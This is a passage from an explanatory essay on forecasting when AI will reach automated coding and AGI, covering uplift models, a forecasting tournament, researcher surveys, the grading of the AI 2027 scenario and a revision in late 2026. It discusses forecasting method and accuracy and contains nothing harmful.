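- **Revenue**, meaning the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer. They relate past revenue to AI capability and guess how much a company would be earning when it first has an Automated Coder.

Each author chose weights for the three anchors, and the model mixes the resulting forecasts in those proportions, a method called linear pooling. Uplift gets the most weight. It is harder to measure than a time horizon, but the authors have a clearer idea of what level of it to look for.

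#### The simple uplift model

The authors also published a version of the uplift method that anyone can check by hand. An uplift of 1× means that AI gives no help, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2× in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20× for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

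number of doublings = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25

At five months each, the doublings take about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

None of the three inputs is well established. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04× to 1.2×, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey in April, the average answer was 4×, up from 1.25× seven months earlier, which means that uplift minus 1 had doubled about every two months. The authors raised that doubling time to about three and a half months to allow for an unusually strong new model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower.

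The table shows how the date changes with the starting uplift and the doubling time. The eight- and twelve-month rows are for comparison and aren't the authors' estimates.

| Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift of 1.2× in August 2026 | Uplift of 2× | Uplift of 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | July 2028 | November 2027 | May 2027 |
| 5 months | May 2029 | May 2028 | September 2027 |
| 8 months | January 2031 | June 2029 | May 2028 |
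| 12 months | March 2033 | November 2030 | April 2029 |

The choice of target affects the forecast less. Setting it to 32×, the full model's estimate of the uplift from an Automated Coder, would move the central date from May to September 2028. Better measurements of uplift and its growth would therefore improve this method more.

#### What three similar answers are worth

All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which surprised the authors and somewhat encouraged them. Kokotajlo also made his own forecast slightly more confident because of this agreement.

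That step is only partly justified. The anchors do use different data, and a forecast based on time horizons could easily have given a date in a different decade from one based on revenue. But all three depend on the same model of how effective compute will grow, so an unexpected slowdown in that growth would delay all three dates. The same few people also chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, with one exception for Lifland, and accept that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. Three anchors chosen this way are better evidence than one, but much weaker evidence than estimates from three separate teams.

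#### From the model to a personal forecast

After running the model, each author made a final adjustment for what it leaves out. These were their all-things-considered forecasts for the Automated Coder in August, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
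| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters work together, use the same model and discuss the same evidence. Their 10th percentiles lie within five months of one another and their medians within about two years, but their 90th percentiles are spread over forty years. They largely agree about what happens if present trends continue, but disagree about how likely something is to stop them. None of the three anchors measures that likelihood.

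Halstead's adjustment is an example of the widening step. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Giving the model 85% of the weight and a much slower world the other 15% produces about the same figures, if the chances in the slower world are 3% by 2030 and 23% by 2035. Lifland moved the dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland had found that a similar correction to the group's previous model looked right in hindsight.

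The group shortened its forecasts in November, but the August figures are still a useful example of method because they separate the model's contribution from what each person added.

### The tournament puzzle

People sometimes give an overall forecast that clashes with their own views about its parts. The clearest case comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of various disasters and technologies, argued in teams and revised their answers.

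Some of the questions closely matched inputs to the Direct Approach, Epoch AI's compute model. Hadshar entered the forecasters' answers on spending and algorithmic progress, kept Epoch's values for the other inputs, and compared the output with what the same groups said when asked directly about transformative AI.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
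| Direct Approach with the group's inputs | 53% | 65% |
| The group's direct answer | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters' two figures differ by a factor of 14, even though their inputs were already pessimistic. They expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 6–11% a year, while Epoch's range, based on past trends, was 34–91%.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. In the direct question, AI counted as transformative only if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year. Someone could believe that AI will be able to do most scientific work by 2070 and still doubt that the economy will ever grow that fast. When asked about AGI, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labor or transform the world to a similar degree, superforecasters and experts gave higher answers of 13% and 25%, though 13% is still far below 53%.

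The forecasters probably also rejected the model. The tournament never asked them how much compute transformative AI would need, but Hadshar thinks they would have disputed Epoch's answer. A superforecaster who thought transformative AI by 2070 was impossible unless the Direct Approach was right would arrive at the 3.75% by giving the approach a 7% chance of being right, and at the 13% by giving it a 25% chance. Giving it only 7% would be a very harsh judgment, especially since this calculation excludes any other route to transformative AI.

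Carelessness may explain some of the rest. The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, which is inconsistent, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts were even less consistent, at 16% and 10%. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at half or more, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072. Small differences between medians can arise by accident, but people who had thought the question through would probably have left fewer inconsistencies.

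#### Which figure deserves more trust

A direct answer has the advantage that it can include everything a person knows, such as doubts about regulation or scaling, while a model includes only what its builder put in. That would favor the 3.75% if the forecasters had said which step of the model they rejected and why. Without such a reason, a low number may only reflect a feeling that the event is too strange to happen.

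The evidence since 2022 also counts against the low figure. The median superforecaster expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Epoch later estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed, and training costs have since grown faster than the top of Epoch's range. When the institute asked a panel of superforecasters about AGI in the spring of 2026, the median answers implied about a 40% chance by 2047. The panel and the definition of AGI were different, but superforecasters as a group have moved most of the way towards the model's estimate.

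The 53% estimate may still be wrong, because it combined spending forecasts that turned out far too low with a compute requirement that could be off by several orders of magnitude. Two errors in opposite directions can produce a plausible number. For a reader in 2022, roughly 20–40% by 2070 would have been easier to defend than either 53% or the superforecasters' 13% for AGI. Averaging those two figures, for example, gives 33%, which amounts to giving the model an even chance of being roughly right.

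Forecasters should work out both the model's forecast and their overall forecast, then explain any difference. They should either name the assumption that fails or move the overall forecast towards the model.

### Do precise numbers hide ignorance?

Every input to a pooled forecast of 31.9% was partly a guess, but the result looks like a measurement. Critics worry that officials will treat it like an unemployment rate. Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions among the least robust signals available, well below trends in compute and investment. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimize around.

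Their model is defense planning. Governments prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would matter enormously. For AI, they suggest that agencies write plans for several futures, including one in which AGI comes within a few years, and sort their policies by how much each depends on timing:

- Some measures are useful on almost any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems.
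- Others make sense only on particular timelines. Strict safety rules in the near term assume that powerful AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to job losses assumes that it isn't.
- Agencies should decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Examples include AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or that automates more than half of AI research.

This is good advice for a government that can't tell whether to plan for 2030 or 2045, and it makes the choice of pooling method much less important. It also has drawbacks, which Sarma and colleagues discuss. Money spent on an unlikely scenario isn't available for present problems, and rules written too early can burden small companies and discourage useful research. The argument that it is better to be over-prepared can justify almost any expense if nobody asks how likely the danger is. If the shortest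 timelines are right, many of the proposed institutions wouldn't be ready in time to help.

Scenario planning therefore doesn't remove the need for probabilities. A planner who spends more on one scenario than on another has already made a judgement about their chances, and writing it down lets other people challenge it. Suppose a program costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if AGI arrives by 2035, but is useless otherwise. It is worth funding if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%. Every figure in the invented example, from 24% to 36.5%, is above that threshold, so the choice of pooling method doesn't affect the decision. If the program cost $6 billion, the threshold would be 30%, in the middle of that range, and the planner would have good reason to look for a cheaper program or one that can start small.

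Forecasters can meet most of the objection by rounding the forecast and giving a range. Reporting "about 30%, and between 24% and 37% under other reasonable weights" is more honest than reporting 31.9%. That range covers only the choices the forecaster thought to vary, so the true uncertainty is larger. A reader also needs to know which source affects the forecast most and what the forecast would be without it.

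## How past forecasts have turned out

AGI has not arrived, so forecasts can't yet be compared with the actual date. So far, only forecasts of early dates can be shown to be wrong. The date in Herbert Simon's prediction passed in 1985 and the date in Hans Moravec's passed in 2010, but a forecast of 2060 can't be shown to be too early until 2060. Every AGI forecast whose date has passed was therefore too early, and that would still be true if AGI arrived tomorrow.

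Sarma and colleagues regard scoring long-range forecasts as an unsolved problem. But people can score predictions of nearer events, such as year-end benchmark results, and of inputs such as revenue or training compute. They can also check whether a forecaster has revised their dates sensibly as evidence came in.

### Predictions from before 2012

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the best-known study of old AI predictions in 2012. Of the 257 statements about AI since 1950 that they examined, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the statement. If people in every decade say "about twenty years", they are probably expressing a general feeling that AI is hard but possible, because an estimate of the remaining time should get shorter as the years pass if it is based on evidence.

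Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so their non-expert group included experts who had offered a model or an argument.

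The clustering doesn't depend on that column, but the collection includes only statements that people chose to make in public, and someone who expects AI in 150 years has little reason to make one.

### Milestones in the researcher surveys

Grace's surveys avoid that problem because her team chose the milestones and asked a whole field about them. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 2016 and 2022 answers on 32 milestones with what AI had done by 2023. The table shows some of these milestones, and its theorem row uses a more recent result.

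| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
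| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |

In 2023, the 2016 survey answers looked very accurate. By Alexander's count, six milestones had come earlier than the median date and six later, and only Angry Birds fell outside the researchers' 90% interval. The 2022 answers looked very inaccurate, because by 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median date and eight before the 90% interval began. It had reached some of them before the survey took place.

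The contrast is partly due to grading the forecasts so soon. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so in 2023 a milestone could count as early but not as late. Still, eight of the 32 milestones came so early that researchers had given less than a 10% chance of it. If those odds had been right, about three would have. ChatGPT accounted for five of the nine, so this was closer to one large surprise than to eight separate ones.

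The 2016 survey also looks less accurate now. Researchers were right about many of the milestones they expected within a few years, but their forecast for research mathematics was about forty years too late, an error nobody could see in 2023.

In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date for a milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had always answered "five years from now." Delaying a forecast is reasonable when AI has missed the milestone, but respondents also delayed their forecast for poker by eight years, even though AI had already won at it.

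AI Impacts surveyed researchers again after the 2023 round, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents their answers from 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in December 2024 the median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

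### Forecasting tournaments and panels

Skilled forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In 2021, forecasters working for the statistician Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, would be about 13% by June 2022. The actual figure was about 50%.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a wider test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, on subjects from renewable energy to AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall.

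Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. One of those outcomes was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

The Brier score is a common way to grade such answers:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

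The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. For an event that happened, a forecast of 9.7% scores 0.82 and a forecast of 24.6% scores 0.57. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would score 0.25. But the averages cover only a few questions, and the same burst of progress in language models settled most of them. They show that superforecasters missed that burst, but don't prove that they always underestimate AI.

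More recently, in the spring of 2026, the LEAP panel predicted how high the record for METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

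The panel was in effect predicting a doubling every seven months, since growth from 1.5 to 3.5 hours is 1.2 doublings and 255 days were left in the year. That matches METR's long-run trend since 2019, but in newer data the 50% horizon had been doubling every three to four months. Todd, who also sits on the panel, had predicted six hours by the end of 2026, and in October this seemed on track.

Todd scored several other predictions:

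- **Mathematics.** Todd expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists did. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- **Revenue.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It passed $100 billion in July.
- **The wider economy.** Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

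Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, predicted advances slightly too early. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as "six to eighteen months" would have produced good forecasts.

Todd says two mistakes made the forecasts of progress too slow. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how scores rise. When a model improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test can represent about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

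### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

The *AI 2027* scenario contained dozens of dated, checkable claims. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary recount in July gave 75%, and by August the group's estimate was 70–90%, as Todd notes.

If progress is slower than in the scenario, the events it depicted would happen later. The scenario was published in April 2025 and depicted AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same advance would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 90%, it would run from about March 2027 to the spring of 2028.

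Individual results varied widely around the average. In 2025, revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario, and by September 2026 Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose much more slowly than predicted. The scenario had 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. AI also helped programmers less than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo now think they overestimated this help even for the start of 2025.

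The grade also depends on which version of the forecast is used and how the predictions are averaged. The 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the overall February figure from about 65% to 75%.

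The *AI 2027* scenario looks less accurate when the comparison uses companies' own work. Naam calculates that its task lengths were 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally at 80% success, and 114 times as long as Google's. Lifland and Kokotajlo's figures come mostly from benchmarks, revenue and compute, which are easier to measure than whether AI can do a researcher's job.

A scenario describes one possible course of events rather than assigning probabilities. This one deliberately runs faster than its authors' median dates imply, so they should have expected real progress to be somewhat slower. If progress ends up at 80% of the scenario's pace, that would be a fairly good result for a detailed story written in early 2025.

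### How the authors' dates have moved

When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. By early 2026 it was 2030, and Lifland's median had moved later too. Both then moved their forecasts earlier. The table shows their medians for the Automated Coder.

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
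| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April. METR had revised its tasks and new models had kept to the faster trend, so both authors shortened their estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 seemed so impressive. A requirement one-third as long takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, or about six months less if each doubling takes four months. So perhaps a third of Kokotajlo's eighteen-month move came from lowering the requirement rather than from faster measured progress.

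Many other people who publish repeated forecasts also moved their predicted dates later during 2025 and earlier in the first months of 2026. They were watching the same models and charts, so their agreement is weak evidence that the revisions were right.

### The November 2026 revision

The largest change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the extra speed, so the speedup due to AI was

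1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lifland and colleagues estimated that a 1.7-times speedup from AI put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive of the three, had implied a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

They then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher again in six ways:

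| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model of runaway software progress | Some time in 2027 |
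| The group's full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations are too cautious because they leave out the further speedup from better AI. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the second method too optimistic. The date from Davidson's model depends on the assumption that software improvements can lead to further software improvements without more chips.

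The full model was filtered by keeping its existing input ranges, discarding every simulated future that didn't match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026, and taking the median date of the rest. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May moved the date later, because in most of the futures selected by the November figure alone, the speedup grew faster than these two figures imply.

Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but very few simulations survive it here, so the result depends on unusual combinations of inputs that nobody had examined closely. Filtering also treats the 1.7 as known. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's recalculations under other assumptions about test difficulty gave total speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR described the 80% share as a guess.

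Someone who accepted the 4% probability should have raised it to 50% only if METR's findings were 24 times as likely with a real speedup as without one. METR's unpublished evidence may be that strong, but outsiders can't check it.

Lifland and colleagues concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their modeling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They also tried to explain why the August model had failed, but called that analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm answer.

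### Learning, overconfidence or noise

Good forecasters change their forecasts when they see new evidence, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next change. Someone who puts a probability at 40% today and expects to put it at 60% next month already has a reason to raise it now. A long run of changes in one direction therefore suggests that the forecaster reacts too slowly to evidence.

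The amount of movement is informative too. If a consistent forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all later changes, added up until the question resolves, should average

p × (1 − p)

For a forecast that starts at 40%, the squared changes have an expected total of 0.24. Suppose a forecaster goes from 40% to 20%, then to 60%, then to 30%, and the event happens. Counting the final move to 100%, the squared changes add up to 0.78, more than three times the expected total. One case could be bad luck, but a forecaster who did this on many questions would be reacting to noise.

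Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their forecasts too few times for either test to prove much. They moved their dates earlier in April, August and November, but three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Other evidence does suggest that forecasters in general react slowly. The LEAP panel's spring forecast matched METR's old growth rate, and Todd admits he trusted the new trend only halfway.

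In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that many people who revised their timelines in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. Mowshowitz also worries that some have now gone too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Both criticisms can be right. The moves in April and August look mostly like learning, because several new models had kept to the faster trend. The November move depends much more on one noisy estimate from one company, so it is more likely to be an overreaction. The August forecast was probably also too confident, because the forecasters knew that their inputs were largely guesses, though even a well-calibrated model will sometimes give less than a 4% chance to something that then happens.

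A revised forecast is easiest to trust when the forecaster can say what was wrong with the old one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the 50% time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks now seems to be about twenty times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas its author had expected about four times. The author therefore knows which estimate to change and by how much. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues know that their model missed the speedup but not which part of the model failed, so they can't be sure that the rest still works.

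### Why a good record may not carry over

Moravec was roughly right about hardware but wrong about human-level AI, because a hardware forecast doesn't establish how much hardware AGI needs. Accuracy on Epoch AI's 2025 questions also did not distinguish people with early timelines from people with late ones.

When AGI arrives also depends on the tasks that AI masters last, and forecasters have been bad at identifying them. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers in 2022 expected AI to reach milestones and the actual order. They expected Angry Birds first, but AI still hadn't reached that milestone in 2023. Errors in both directions can cancel in an average, but not when AI has to master every task. If AI independently had a 90% chance of mastering each of 32 tasks by some date, it would have only about a 3% chance of mastering them all. In practice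 one general system may master many tasks at once, as ChatGPT did, so the true chance would be higher.

The subject of the forecasts is also shifting from technology toward politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* and found that its technical claims mostly held up, including chatbots that reason in written notes and a largest training run of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, but that its claims about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. If a new law or an international agreement decides whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2035, being good at extending compute trends won't help forecasters much.

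Even a correct forecast of automated AI research might not give the date of AGI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's finding is evidence only about AI doing AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate this research, but expect progress in other fields to wait for data that developers can't generate in a lab. A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues predict, and still need years to build an AI that matches the best lawyers, managers and doctors.
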